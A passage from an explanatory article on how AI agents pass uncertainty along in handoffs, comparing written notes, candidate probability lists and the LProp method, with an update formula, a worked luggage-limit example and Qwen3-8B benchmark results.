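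A short written note can give the planning agent more information, such as "Four per passenger, according to one forum post. I found no official policy." The agent could then look for the policy before buying tickets. Notes also work with closed models, and people can read them. In the same experiment, a verbal description reached 0.785.

If every agent forwards all the earlier notes, each handoff carries more tokens than the last. At 128 tokens per note, the twentieth handoff carries 2,560 tokens, and the agents will have read almost 27,000 tokens of notes in total. The research agent also can't report a doubt it never had, which is a reason to include the source as well as the agent's confidence. The planning agent can then judge a forum post for itself.

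A third option is to pass on the alternatives that the research agent rejected. The group behind the laundering paper developed this idea further. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, have an agent pass on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed copy of the model's internal state for that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network updates the probabilities:

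$$w_i \propto \big[(1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\, p_i\big]\,e^{r_i}$$

b_i is candidate i's probability at the handoff, p_i is its probability according to the new evidence, and α sets how much the new evidence counts. The adjustment r_i depends on the internal state passed along with the candidate.

In the woodchuck case, the research agent might pass on 70% for four, 25% for two and 5% for anything else. The planning agent then finds a ferry timetable that suggests 10% for four, 85% for two and 5% for anything else. With α at 0.5 and no further adjustment, the result is 40% for four and 55% for two, so the plan changes. If the research agent had passed on only "four, 70%", the planning agent wouldn't have known that two was the main alternative.

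Shi and colleagues give a real example from a statistics question. The first agent put 91.6% on the wrong option and 5.1% on the right one. After reading another agent's derivation, the system moved 76.9% to the right option, and a check of the derivation raised this to 87.3%. They chose this case afterward, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

An experiment with Qwen3-8B compared different handoffs to find out which information matters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the new evidence arrived.

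| What the second agent receives | BoolQ | StrategyQA | Mathematics | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's accuracy, for comparison | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Candidates and probabilities | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Text summary of the evidence, 128 tokens | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Candidates, probabilities and internal state (LProp) | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

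LProp did best on all four sets, but the text summary was within two percentage points of it on each. The probabilities of the rejected answers helped much less alone. For most developers, a short summary of the evidence looks like the better choice, because it provides most of the benefit without requiring access to the model's internal state.

LProp can use less computation than methods that make the agent reflect at length. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, it used 578 tokens per question, while AUQ, which stores written explanations and prompts the agent to reconsider when it is uncertain, used 4,733. Averaged over eight settings, LProp used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ. Running time may not fall as much, because reading and storing internal states also takes computation.

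Internal states seem to carry the most information about uncertainty, judging by their AUROC of 0.874 in the laundering experiment. They also help predict wrong answers. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, an estimator that uses internal states predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy. On StrategyQA, it beat the best alternative only narrowly, 0.72 to 0.69.

This approach is hard to use in practice, though, and people can't read the result. Developers need access to the internal states, which closed models usually don't provide. They also have to train the extra components on labeled questions, between 512 and 4,096 per setting in the LProp tests, and may have to retrain them when they change the model. Those tests used the same model for both agents, and a handoff between different companies' models would be harder.

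LProp can select only from the answers on the original list. On BoolQ, where the answer is always yes or no, it corrected 182 of the first agent's 291 errors. On HotpotQA, where the list came from four sampled answers, it corrected 21 of 267. If the research agent never considered a limit of two, LProp can't switch to that answer, but it can move probability to "anything else", which would give the planning agent a reason to search again before booking.
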